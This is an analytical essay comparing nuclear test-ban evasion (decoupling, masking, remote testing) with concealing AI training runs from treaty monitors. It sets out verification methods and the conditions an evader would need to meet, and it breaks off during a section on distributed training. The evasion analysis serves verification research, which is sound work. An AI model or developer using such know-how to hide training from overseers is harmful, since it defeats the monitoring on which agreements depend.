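# Hidden AI Training and the Lessons of Nuclear Test-Ban Evasion

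## Test bans, training runs and what a monitor looks for

An AI training run is undeclared if an agreement bans it or requires the developer to report it, and the developer or its government hides it from the monitor. Strictly speaking, nobody has carried one out, because no such agreement is in force. Researchers have drafted a few such agreements, and all of them face a problem familiar to arms-control negotiators. A state that signs a limit might break it in secret, and the other signatories want to know in advance how likely they are to notice.

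Scientists have studied for decades how a state might hide an underground nuclear test, how much of the signal would still escape, and which instruments would detect it. The same questions apply to AI training, though the two activities have little in common physically. An explosion lasts a fraction of a second and can register on instruments thousands of kilometres away. A training run goes on for months inside a building, and its main outward signs are waste heat and heavy electricity use.

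### The test ban and its monitoring system

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose. An earlier treaty, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical review of the treaty for the United States, every known test since China's last atmospheric shot in 1980 took place underground. An evader would also have reason to test underground, because rock can contain the radioactive debris and hide details of the test.

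The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because all 44 states listed in it must ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The monitoring system runs all the same. An organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, operates a network of more than 300 stations called the International Monitoring System. The National Research Council lists them by type:

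- Seismic stations (50 primary and 120 auxiliary) record waves that travel through the earth. They are the main tool against underground tests.
- Hydroacoustic stations (11) listen for sound in the oceans.
- Infrasound stations (60) pick up very low-frequency sound in the air.
- Radionuclide stations (80) collect radioactive particles, and the plan equips 40 of them to catch xenon as well, a gas that can seep out through fractures in the rock.

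A seismic record can show that something exploded, but the explosion could have come from a large chemical charge. Radionuclide stations are important because they can detect certain isotopes of xenon that point to a nuclear source.

All of this goes to the International Data Centre, also in Vienna, which merges the records and sends member states a bulletin of events. The National Research Council divides monitoring into detection (something happened), location, identification (it was an explosion and not an earthquake), and characterisation and attribution (how large, whether nuclear, and whose). The CTBTO mostly just detects and locates events. The treaty leaves the rest to the member states, so they decide whether to call an event a violation.

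States also make that decision using national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and other remote collection. A state can concentrate these on the countries that worry it, whereas the treaty's planners spread the international stations to cover the globe evenly. The National Research Council rated the American system as better than the international one, but much of the American system is secret, so Washington cannot always show others what it has seen. The international data give everyone a common record to use in arguments.

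A monitoring system's detection threshold is the smallest event it can be relied on to detect, and it differs by environment. In its earlier review, from 2002, the Council judged that the completed network would detect and identify explosions of one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) with high confidence anywhere, as long as nobody tried to hide them. It put the detection threshold at 10 to 100 tons underground and one ton under water. But it also warned that an inspection might be needed to confirm that an underground explosion below a few kilotons was nuclear. The treaty provides for on-site inspections only after it enters into force, so they are not yet available to settle doubtful cases.

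### What a large training run is

A developer trains a model by passing a huge body of text or other data through it and gradually adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Specialised chips do the arithmetic, and training the largest models takes thousands of them, wired together, for weeks or months.

The size of a run has a natural unit. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP plays roughly the part that yield plays for an explosion. A common rule of thumb gives the total as

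C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses at each step and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction for each token, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

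Running a trained model to produce answers, which specialists call inference, skips the correction step and takes only about 2 × N FLOP per token. For the same model, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, or half a second of work for one modern chip. But a service that produces 100 million such answers a day uses about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, close to the amount used to train the model. A monitor therefore cannot tell from the amount of computing in a data centre whether it was used for training or inference. Newer training methods make the two even harder to tell apart, because a model that learns by trial and error spends much of its training producing answers for a program to score.

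Chips differ in speed, so analysts count capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, and a chip that does the same work in half the time counts as two. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision typical for training. In a real run it might reach 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, which is a little more than the average draw of an American household. Ten thousand of them need about 14 megawatts continuously.

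### Where the existing and proposed lines fall

Two laws already use training FLOP to decide which AI models face extra rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission and do more to assess and reduce risks, though it can contest the classification. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers of models above it must publish safety information about them and report serious incidents, and the largest companies must also publish a safety framework. Neither law limits the size of training runs or creates obligations between governments.

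An actual ceiling on training compute appears only in proposals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft is strict, in keeping with the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they work, that AI much smarter than humans would probably lead to human extinction. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring. Smaller runs are unrestricted.

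The table shows the hardware needed to reach each line in 90 days, using the figures above (an H100 working at 40% of its peak and drawing 1.4 kilowatts).

| Line | Source | Above the line | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Scher and colleagues (proposal) | Approval and monitoring | about 3 | about 4.5 kW |
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues (proposal) | Ban | about 320 | about 450 kW |
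| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Notification and risk duties | about 3,200 | about 4.5 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | Publication and incident reports | about 32,000 | about 45 MW |

These numbers are rough, and newer chips reduce the power needed. Still, a stricter rule means a monitor has to find smaller operations. A run at California's threshold needs a large industrial site, while a run at the proposed ceiling needs a few hundred chips, which would fit in an ordinary server room.

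Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low ceiling. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that setting the ceiling too high would do enormous harm. They also note that several capable models are only slightly above it, citing estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. To enforce the ceiling, their coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones as factories make them, and monitor what the chips do. Monitoring starts with distinguishing inference on existing models from the training of new ones.

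Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations. This has no real parallel in nuclear testing, where a kiloton is the same today as it was in 1963. Scher and colleagues concede that models trained at their ceiling will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes effect. A monitor might have to watch for smaller and smaller runs just to keep the same protection.

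### The state of international talks

No international agreement now limits the training of AI models or requires states to declare their training runs to each other. The closest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue between the United States and China, which so far has been about other matters.

The two governments announced the dialogue after a summit in Washington in late September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching passages from the two official announcements. In both, the sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, but neither passage mentions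 training.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that the summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that even an incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. A regime for declaring training runs would also need domestic reporting and an agreed threshold, but the threshold would be measured in FLOP instead of harm.

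Describing the agenda on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone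 would monitor compliance.

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網), says that both sides had by then confirmed the follow-up session for 27 November, after a first session in September under Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Three days before that date, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the session discuss the duties of developers before they release a system. Release comes after training, so even this more ambitious agenda does not cover the training run itself.

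The United States restricts computing power across borders, but it does so unilaterally. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips again in mid-November, this time including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Such rules control access to hardware without regulating what is trained on it, and China has not agreed to them. Trump told the Shenzhen gathering that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported. There is currently no agreement on training runs, so research on hidden runs examines how someone might break a hypothetical one.

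### Two places to hide a run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, discusses what a monitor would have to establish if the agreement did exist. It starts from the difference between declared computing, which the owner reports, and undeclared computing. For declared computing, the monitor has to check that the chips produced the models and outputs listed in the report, and that those models have the properties the rules require. A developer could cheat by lying about a run that the monitor knows of. A hidden run is a different problem because there is no report to check.

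Baker and colleagues describe two places where a developer could hide a training run. It could use a data centre that the monitor already knows about and report some of the chips as idle or busy with something else. Or it could use chips that the monitor has never found, either in a secret data centre or scattered in a large, decentralised collection.

At a known data centre, the monitor has an address and perhaps a right of access. It can use compute accounting, which means checking that the declared work explains all the computing the site could have done. If a site could have performed 10^26 operations in a quarter and its owner can account for only half, the other half needs an explanation. With an undeclared site, the monitor has no total to check against. It must first find the building or notice that chips are missing, which is closer to intelligence work than to auditing.

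Baker and colleagues describe six approaches that could each serve as a separate check. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. They treat satellite images and public records only as less robust supplements.

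By contrast, test-ban monitoring relies mostly on distant instruments such as seismometers, which can monitor a state without its permission. A monitor of AI training would depend far more on access and on insiders. It would also start with much less in place. The CTBTO had certified 264 stations by February 2011, up from three in October 2000, whereas Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or stress-tested. They think a determined state could probably evade the equipment-based checks until research has advanced substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

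Baker and colleagues study only the use of thousands of chips for several months, which by the arithmetic above means training runs of about 10^25 FLOP or more. The ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues is ten times lower, so methods that suit one scale would not necessarily suit the other.

### Pairing the evasion scenarios

The National Research Council recounts that its 2002 review considered several schemes for hiding a nuclear test and found only two plausible. In decoupling, the evader detonates the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy becomes seismic waves. In masking, the evader hides the test among lawful events with similar signals, such as large chemical blasts at a mine. The review concluded that both would be hard to carry out, with a significant chance of detection for all but very low yields. Remote-location evasion, which means acting where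 monitoring is sparse or where nobody can trace the event to a state, was not on the review's list of plausible schemes, but it belongs in the comparison because location matters so much in the search for a data centre.

The pairings below between these schemes and AI training are inferences from how each scheme affects the monitor's evidence. Neither the National Research Council nor Baker and colleagues make these pairings.

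| Test-ban scenario | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the run takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Training split across small sites that work alone for many steps and exchange updates only now and then (low-communication training) | Undeclared sites |
| Masking | Training hidden among commercial workloads | Undeclared use of a known data centre |
| Remote-location evasion | A hidden data centre in a thinly monitored place or a third country | Undeclared site |

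The comparison in the first row is the loosest. A decoupled explosion releases its full energy but sends out a weaker signal. Splitting a training run reduces the computing actually done at each site, so it resembles testing below the detection threshold at least as much as it resembles decoupling. That comparison is also imperfect, because ten small training sites might still produce one large model if they can combine their updates well enough, whereas a state that keeps its nuclear tests very small gives up most of what a large test would teach it and can't make up the loss by running more of them.

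## How test-ban scientists judged whether a cheating plan would work

Scientists first proposed decoupling in 1959, and American negotiators presented it at test-ban talks with Britain and the Soviet Union. Experts then disagreed for half a century about how large a test it could hide. Some put the limit at one or two kilotons, others at 20 or even 50. Much of the disagreement was about individual steps, such as whether engineers could dig a big enough cavity. But a state that could manage each step separately might still fail to carry out a secret test.

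The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), the earlier of the two American reviews, therefore assessed whether the plan as a whole could work. It listed what an evader would have to get right and considered how plausible it was that all of it would go right in the same project.

### Ten conditions for one secret test

The panel's list has ten questions for a state that is considering a decoupled test. In shortened form, the state would have to:

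- find a region with suitable salt or rock
- make sure the region is remote, under its control and able to handle the logistics
- dig a large, strong cavity in secret and hide the material that comes out
- predict the signals from very limited experience of explosions in cavities
- weaken the seismic waves of a larger test as much as a small American experiment did in 1966
- keep the explosion from being bigger than planned, which would make the cavity less effective
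- choose a site where modern networks would not detect and identify the remaining signal
- contain the radioactive material, including gas
- test at high enough yields, and often enough, to develop a usable weapon
- keep everyone quiet, including the people who need the results

The panel accepted that some items were not hard. Thick salt deposits exist in Russia and the United States, for example, and engineers know ways to hide excavated material. For some other items, the panel acknowledged that specialists were confident they could solve the problem, but an evader needs all of these specialists to be right.

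This changed the panel's estimate of the largest test that a state could hide. The network could detect a normal explosion as small as about 100 tons, and the best decoupling on record weakened the signal by a factor of 70, so the implied limit was 7 kilotons. The panel rejected that figure because of the "numerous obstacles that must simultaneously be overcome", and concluded that no state could reliably hide a test larger than one or two kilotons. It reached this lower limit by expert judgement rather than calculation, and admitted that specialists had trouble agreeing on any single maximum.

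Past tests give a rough figure for one item on the list, the chance of keeping radioactive gas from escaping. The National Research Council reported in 2012 that instruments outside the test sites had measured noble gases (unreactive gases such as xenon) from about half of all Soviet tests. It suggested treating 50% as the highest chance of containment for an experienced nuclear state, with newcomers doing somewhat worse. An evader that made containment its priority might do better than the Soviet Union, which had less reason to hide tests that no treaty banned. But detectors have improved, and an explosion in a cavity doesn't melt the surrounding rock, so some of the usual ways of containing the gas don't work.

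### The schemes that remained in 2012

The National Research Council expanded the list in 2012 to nine headings with about thirty questions. Some of the new questions are about cost, satellites that could measure the ground moving above a cavity, and cleaning up before inspectors arrive. Another is whether the test would be small enough to stay undetected even if detection improves. This matters to an evader because seismic stations keep their recordings, which someone may reanalyse years later with better methods.

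The National Research Council again judged that, apart from testing below detection levels, only decoupling and mine masking deserved serious discussion. It considered several other schemes and thought none likely to succeed. To hide a test in an earthquake, for instance, a state would have to bury the device, wait perhaps years for a large earthquake nearby, and then recognise it and fire within minutes. Even then, modern instruments could separate the two signals. Another scheme, filling the cavity with carbon to absorb energy, failed in very small American tests decades ago.

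Testing below detection levels is different because the evader has almost nothing to hide. The Council accepted that no known remote technique can detect a properly contained test with a tiny yield. But it found that a state would gain no significant advantage from testing below one ton, although such tests might help Russia maintain its existing weapons. The Council therefore counted a scheme as a serious threat only if it was useful as well as secret.

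The Council found the two remaining schemes credible only for explosions below a few kilotons worldwide, and below a few hundred tons at well-monitored locations. It thought Russia and China would have the best chance of success because they have the most testing experience among the states that might try.

### Multiplying the odds

Neither panel attached a probability to each item on its list. But the reasoning has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that a plan needs n conditions to hold, that each holds with probability s, and that they are independent, meaning that the success of one says nothing about the success of another. The chance that the whole plan works is then

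P = s^n

The table shows how quickly this falls.

| Chance that each condition holds | 5 conditions | 10 conditions | 30 conditions | 100 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

An evader that must meet ten conditions, and has a 90% chance of meeting each, is more likely to fail than to succeed. For a 90% chance overall, it needs about a 99% chance of meeting each one. The same is true when one condition has to hold in many places. If a developer splits a training run over a hundred sites, and each site has a 1% chance of exposure, the chance that all of them stay hidden is about 37%.

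The National Research Council calculated that a state with a 90% chance of hiding each test has an 81% chance of hiding two and a 73% chance of hiding three. Nuclear states have historically needed several tests before they trusted a new type of weapon, so the risk of detection would build up over a development programme.

One weak condition also limits the whole plan. If the chance of containing the gas is 50%, the plan's overall chance of success cannot exceed 50%, however carefully the rest is done. If nine other conditions each have a 90% chance of being met, the overall chance is about 19%.

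### When the conditions depend on each other

This calculation assumes that the conditions are independent, but real conditions rarely are. Suppose one secure organisation protects all hundred training sites, and the only danger is a 1% chance of a leak from its headquarters that would expose them all. The chance that every site stays hidden is then 99% instead of 37%, even though the risk at each site is still 1%.

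Most cases would fall somewhere in between. A monitor might not know, for example, how good the evader's security is. Suppose it is equally likely to be excellent, with a 0.1% risk of exposure at each site, or poor, with a 1.9% risk. The average risk is still 1%, but the chance that all hundred sites stay hidden is now about 53%, because good security protects every site at once.

Sites run by one organisation also face a risk that separate sites don't, because someone at headquarters may know every address. A monitor can estimate that risk separately and count it once for the whole project. If the risk of exposure is 10% at headquarters and a further 0.1% at each site, the whole project stays hidden about 81% of the time.

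The exact rule uses conditional probabilities:

P = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × …

Each A is one of the conditions, and each probability assumes the earlier conditions have been met. A state that has already dug a cavity in secret has shown that it can keep its workers quiet, so its chance of keeping the test secret is higher than it seemed at the start. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. A deeper cavity, for example, contains gas better but is harder to build. If ten conditions each have a 90% chance of being met on their own, and nobody knows how they are related, the chance of meeting all ten could be anywhere from zero to 90%.

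Another problem is that an analyst could make the same plan look much worse just by dividing it into smaller steps. Ten conditions at 90% each give a combined probability of 35%, while thirty give 4%. Smaller steps should usually have higher probabilities, but it's easy to forget to raise them. Some of the thirty questions from 2012 are also alternatives, because an evader could dig in salt or hard rock and wouldn't have to solve the problems of both. The product rule is useful for showing how demanding a long plan is, but the exact percentage it gives deserves little trust.

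### The same method for a hidden training run

A developer planning an undeclared training run has to obtain chips without leaving a trace, house and power them, staff the project, keep it running for months, and keep the model and its use secret. The table compares these conditions with the 2002 list. The comparison is an inference from what each condition requires, and neither panel made it.

| Condition for a hidden training run | What could reveal it | Test-ban counterpart |
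|---|---|---|
| Obtain chips without trace | Sales and customs records, missing chips | None on the list |
| House and power them | Construction, equipment orders, electricity use, heat | Partial: building a secret cavity and hiding the seismic signal |
| Staff the project | Hiring, payments, informants | Close: keeping everyone involved quiet |
| Run for months | All the traces of an operating site, for as long as it runs | Weak: repeating tests without detection |
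| Keep the model and its use secret | Leaks, abilities that nobody can explain, large-scale inference | Partial: secrecy among people who need the test results |

The test-ban panels assumed that the evader already had a nuclear device, but in the AI case, buying the hardware may be one of the riskiest parts of the project. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that a monitor has two chances to find the chips, on their way to an undeclared site and after they arrive. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a monitor could probably identify the owners of all but about a million of the 20.2 million chips produced so far. The remaining chips are far more than one hidden training run would need, so chip records alone can't rule out such a run.

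How hard the chips are to house depends on the size of the run. A site with 100,000 H100s needs well over 100 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for that kind of load by monitoring power grids and off-grid generators, while *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes infrared imaging. Baker and colleagues add that data centres contain many specialised parts besides chips, so the records of other suppliers could reveal a secret one. But they expect a hidden site with strong security to be hard to detect through inspections and images. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal, but does not completely rule out that one exists.

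Staffing has the closest counterpart in hidden AI training. The National Research Council thought that a test hidden in a mine could involve thousands of people, any of whom might talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies look for unusual hiring and chip rentals, and interview researchers and people close to them. It also warns that AI research seems harder to detect than comparable past activities, because only chips and data centres have a noticeable physical footprint. Even if every researcher stays loyal, contractors and local residents might notice something at a large hidden data centre, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists both as possible whistleblowers.

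Unlike a single explosion, a hidden training run lasts long enough for the risk of exposure to build up. If a project has a 2% chance of exposure each month, it has an 89% chance of staying hidden for six months and a 62% chance of staying hidden for two years. Construction and purchasing count towards that time, so the project may be at risk long before training starts. The months aren't independent, however. A project that stays hidden for its first year probably has good security, so its risk in the second year is lower than the average.

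Several of the physical difficulties on the 2002 list have no counterpart in AI. A nuclear device that explodes with more force than planned can instantly ruin its concealment. An AI developer decides how many FLOP to use, can stop the run at any point, and can restart a failed run from a saved copy. Computing also doesn't release anything like xenon. Heat and electricity use might show that a building is full of machines, but a monitor would need documents, access to the chips or an informant to establish that the machines are training a forbidden model.

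If each condition has a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five is 59%, compared with 35% for the ten on the nuclear list. This doesn't prove that a training run is easier to hide, since the five conditions could be divided into ten. More importantly, most of the AI conditions depend on people and companies keeping secrets, whereas gas from a nuclear test can leak through cracks in the rock however loyal the workers are. One competent security service could improve the odds on all of those secrecy conditions at once. The AI conditions are therefore probably less independent than the nuclear ones, and multiplying their probabilities would make the monitor too optimistic about catching a cheater.

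### Careful evaders and inattentive monitors

Critics of the test ban thought its supporters underestimated cheating. The foreword to Bailey and Scheber's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2011), an assessment that opposes American ratification, argues that some states will cheat unless verification and enforcement are strong, and that supporters "too often dismiss this problem". Applied to the list of conditions, the objection would be that the method works only if the cheater is careless and the monitor is attentive. A careful state would keep working on each weak point until its plan was likely to succeed, and real monitors miss things.

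The National Research Council calculated how small a cheating state would have to keep a test to make detection unlikely. In the better-monitored parts of Asia, Europe and North Africa, the international network would detect nine out of ten ordinary explosions of 90 tons in hard rock. To reduce the chance of detection to one in ten, a state would have to test at about 35 tons. It also can't be sure how well a cavity will muffle the explosion, so it has to assume a poor result and reduce the yield again. These precautions make detection less likely, but the smaller test is usually less informative.

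This reply is weaker for a state that needs only one test. The Council accepted that such a state might take the risk, for example to fix a problem with an existing warhead or to confirm that a first design works. A state that wants to show off its weapons, as North Korea did, has no reason to hide the test.

Some history supports what the critics say about monitors. In 1977, American intelligence missed South Africa's apparent preparations for a test in the Kalahari desert and learned of them from the Soviet Union, according to the National Academy of Sciences. Western seismologists also failed to recognise 26 explosions at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, most of them below a kiloton, until after the Soviet Union broke up and archives of recordings from Central Asia became available.

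But these failures also show why an evader can't rely on one monitor's inattention. Another government noticed the site in the Kalahari, and outside pressure stopped further work there. In Kazakhstan, the seismologists had lacked recordings made closer to the explosions, and those recordings eventually revealed the tests. Hafemeister (2007), in *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat*, counts thousands of seismometers outside the main monitoring networks, many of which now provide such data. He also argues that the United States would not have misread a small earthquake in the Kara Sea in 1997 if more experts had shared and examined the data.

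AI monitors would have less data collected for other purposes to draw on. Scientists run seismometers to study earthquakes and often publish the data. The nearest equivalents for a data centre are the records of electricity companies, customs offices and equipment suppliers, which are mostly private. Some of these records would belong to the government that is hiding the training run. Extra observers also help less if the same government can silence all of them.

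A developer that makes its training run smaller to avoid detection may give up less than a nuclear tester who makes a test smaller, because better training methods would make up for part of the loss, and more of it each year. Nobody can yet say how much a smaller run would improve the developer's chances of avoiding detection. Seismologists can test their methods on about 60,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or more, as well as on recordings of past nuclear tests. Monitors of AI have no comparable record of hidden data centres, and *How to Catch a GPU* notes that public information is a poor guide to what intelligence agencies could find, so most of the probabilities on the AI list would be guesses for now.

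## Decoupled explosions and training split across small sites

Test-ban scientists know more about decoupling than about most other evasion schemes because American and Soviet teams tried it, setting off nuclear explosions in large cavities and measuring how much weaker the seismic signals were. Developers have also trained AI models on chips spread across many small sites, though openly and at a modest scale. Monitors in both fields have to judge how far the results of small trials apply to a larger attempt at cheating.

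### How a cavity weakens the signal

In an ordinary underground test, rock or backfill surrounds the device tightly. The explosion melts and crushes the nearby rock and permanently pushes the rest outwards, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the same device goes off in the middle of a large cavity, most of its energy heats and compresses the gas inside, and the walls receive a much gentler push. If the push is gentle enough, the rock springs back elastically instead of cracking or flowing, and much less of the energy leaves as seismic waves.

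What matters is the pressure on the cavity wall. A common rule, which bears the name of the American physicist Albert Latter, limits it to half the pressure from the weight of the rock above:

p ≤ ½ × ρ × g × h

Here ρ is the average density of the rock, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the depth. For salt at a depth of one kilometre, the limit is about 100 atmospheres. The pressure itself depends on the energy of the explosion, W, and the volume of the cavity, V:

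p ≈ (γ − 1) × W / V

where γ is a property of the gas. A test with twice the yield therefore needs a cavity with twice the volume. The National Research Council's *Dealing with Evasive Underground Nuclear Testing* (2012), an appendix to its review, gives a radius of about 25 metres for one kiloton in salt at that depth. The volume is about 65,000 cubic metres, or 26 Olympic swimming pools.

Once the rock behaves elastically, a larger cavity barely muffles the explosion any further. The strength of the low-frequency waves depends on the pressure multiplied by the volume, and doubling the volume halves the pressure, so the product stays the same. Decoupling therefore has a maximum effect, which scientists spent years trying to determine.

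### Predictions and experiments

Latter and three colleagues at RAND described the method in a report in March 1959. Earlier that month, a government panel that included Latter had examined it. The panel's chairman, Berkner, sent its report to President Eisenhower's science adviser with the *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*. The report estimated that a cavity could make the signal 700 times weaker than that of an ordinary test in Nevada. The monitoring network then under discussion would have detected ordinary explosions of five kilotons or more, so a state could in theory have hidden a 3.5-megaton explosion. The panel noted that such a large test would be very difficult because of the size and cost of the cavity. It also admitted that it knew nothing about how often deep rock has cracks, and asked for experiments.

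The RAND team calculated that a large cavity would weaken the seismic signal about 300 times. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* describes the Cowboy experiment that followed, in which scientists tested the theory by setting off 20 to 2,000 pounds of conventional explosives in two round cavities in salt. Latter (1960) reported in *Concealment of Underground Explosions* that a charge packed tightly in salt gave a signal about 120 times as strong as the same charge in a cavity. He still considered 300 the best estimate for a nuclear test. The RAND figure compared a cavity in salt with an ordinary explosion in soft volcanic rock, which produces stronger waves than one in salt.

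The first nuclear measurement of decoupling came from a salt dome in Mississippi. According to the Department of Energy's *Salmon, Mississippi, Site*, the United States detonated Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton device, about 830 metres underground on 22 October 1964. The explosion left a cavity, and on 3 December 1966 a second team set off Sterling, a 380-ton device, inside it.

Salmon was about 14 times as powerful as Sterling, so an ordinary explosion of Sterling's size would have given a signal about one-fourteenth as strong. The cavity weakened Sterling's signal by a further factor of 72, to roughly a thousandth of Salmon's. *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967) describes how the scientists also fired about two tons of conventional explosive in the dome for comparison. In *A case study of the seismic source function*, Denny and Goodman (1990) reanalysed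 the data, including records from five stations that had picked up both nuclear tests, and confirmed the factor of 72. They found that full decoupling in a cavity of this kind would weaken the signal only slightly more.

### What the reduction means for a monitor

Seismic magnitude rises by one whenever the amplitude of the waves increases tenfold. A 70-fold cut in amplitude therefore lowers the magnitude by

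log₁₀(70) ≈ 1.85

The National Research Council estimates the magnitude of an ordinary explosion in a geologically stable region as 4.45 + log₁₀(Y), where Y is the yield in kilotons. A one-kiloton test would have a magnitude of 4.45. Full decoupling would reduce it to 2.60, the same as an ordinary explosion of about 14 tons.

The National Research Council rejects the claim, which some people base on this arithmetic, that a 70-kiloton test could pass for one kiloton and escape detection. It says that nobody could fully decouple 70 kilotons, and that the international network would detect the one-kiloton signal anyway.

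An explosion too large for its cavity is only partly decoupled, as a Soviet test showed in 1976. At Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan, Soviet scientists detonated 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity left by a 64-kiloton explosion in 1971. That cavity could fully decouple only about three to five kilotons. The 1971 explosion had a magnitude of 6.06, so an ordinary test of 8 to 10 kilotons at the same depth should have reached about 5.2. The actual magnitude was 4.06, which means the cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of only 12 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the test, and news reports soon identified it as a decoupled explosion.

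The Azgir measurements are evidence against a conclusion that Latter drew from Cowboy. In Cowboy, overloading a small cavity with conventional explosive weakened the decoupling only gradually, so Latter thought that 20 kilotons could go unnoticed in a cavity built for one or two. Modern computer models that reproduce the Sterling results still predict a decoupling factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, about four times the factor that distant stations measured. An evader who trusted such a model could badly underestimate the signal.

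### Nearer stations and higher frequencies

A cavity weakens an explosion's low-frequency waves more than its high-frequency ones. The waves from an explosion are about equally strong up to a certain frequency, which seismologists call the corner frequency, and weaker above it. The corner is at about 2 hertz (cycles per second) for an ordinary ten-kiloton explosion and about 12.5 hertz for the same explosion in a cavity. Between these two frequencies, the ordinary signal weakens as frequency rises, while the smaller decoupled signal stays about as strong as it is at low frequencies. The ordinary signal is therefore about 70 times stronger than the decoupled one at low frequencies, but only about 15 times stronger at 10 hertz.

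High-frequency waves fade quickly with distance, so a monitor needs stations fairly close to the test. Berkner's panel recognised this in 1959 and estimated that extra stations 170 kilometres apart would cut the theoretical advantage of testing in a cavity from 700 times to 350 for a one-kiloton signal.

Monitors now have many regional stations, which often record waves of up to 20 hertz in most of Russia, in North Korea, and near the Chinese and Indian test sites. According to the National Research Council, the international network could detect an ordinary explosion of 15 tons at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, and therefore a fully decoupled one-kiloton explosion there. In northeast China, seismologists have detected conventional explosions of only one or two tons from about 300 kilometres away.

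Geology also narrows the search, because salt is the easiest material in which to make a large, deep cavity, and oil companies and geologists have mapped much of the world's salt. Most of these areas have few earthquakes, and salt miners don't use large explosions, so an unexplained signal quickly attracts attention. Hard rock is more common, but the Council thinks a cautious evader there should count on reducing the signal by a factor of no more than 10 to 20.

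### Why training favours one site

Distance matters in AI training because the chips have to work together. In each step of ordinary training, groups of chips process different pieces of data and calculate how the model's parameters should change. They average their results, apply the same update and begin the next step. *Agora (2026)*, which describes a project to train models over the internet, explains that no step can finish until every chip has finished its work, so one slow or broken chip delays all the others. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours.

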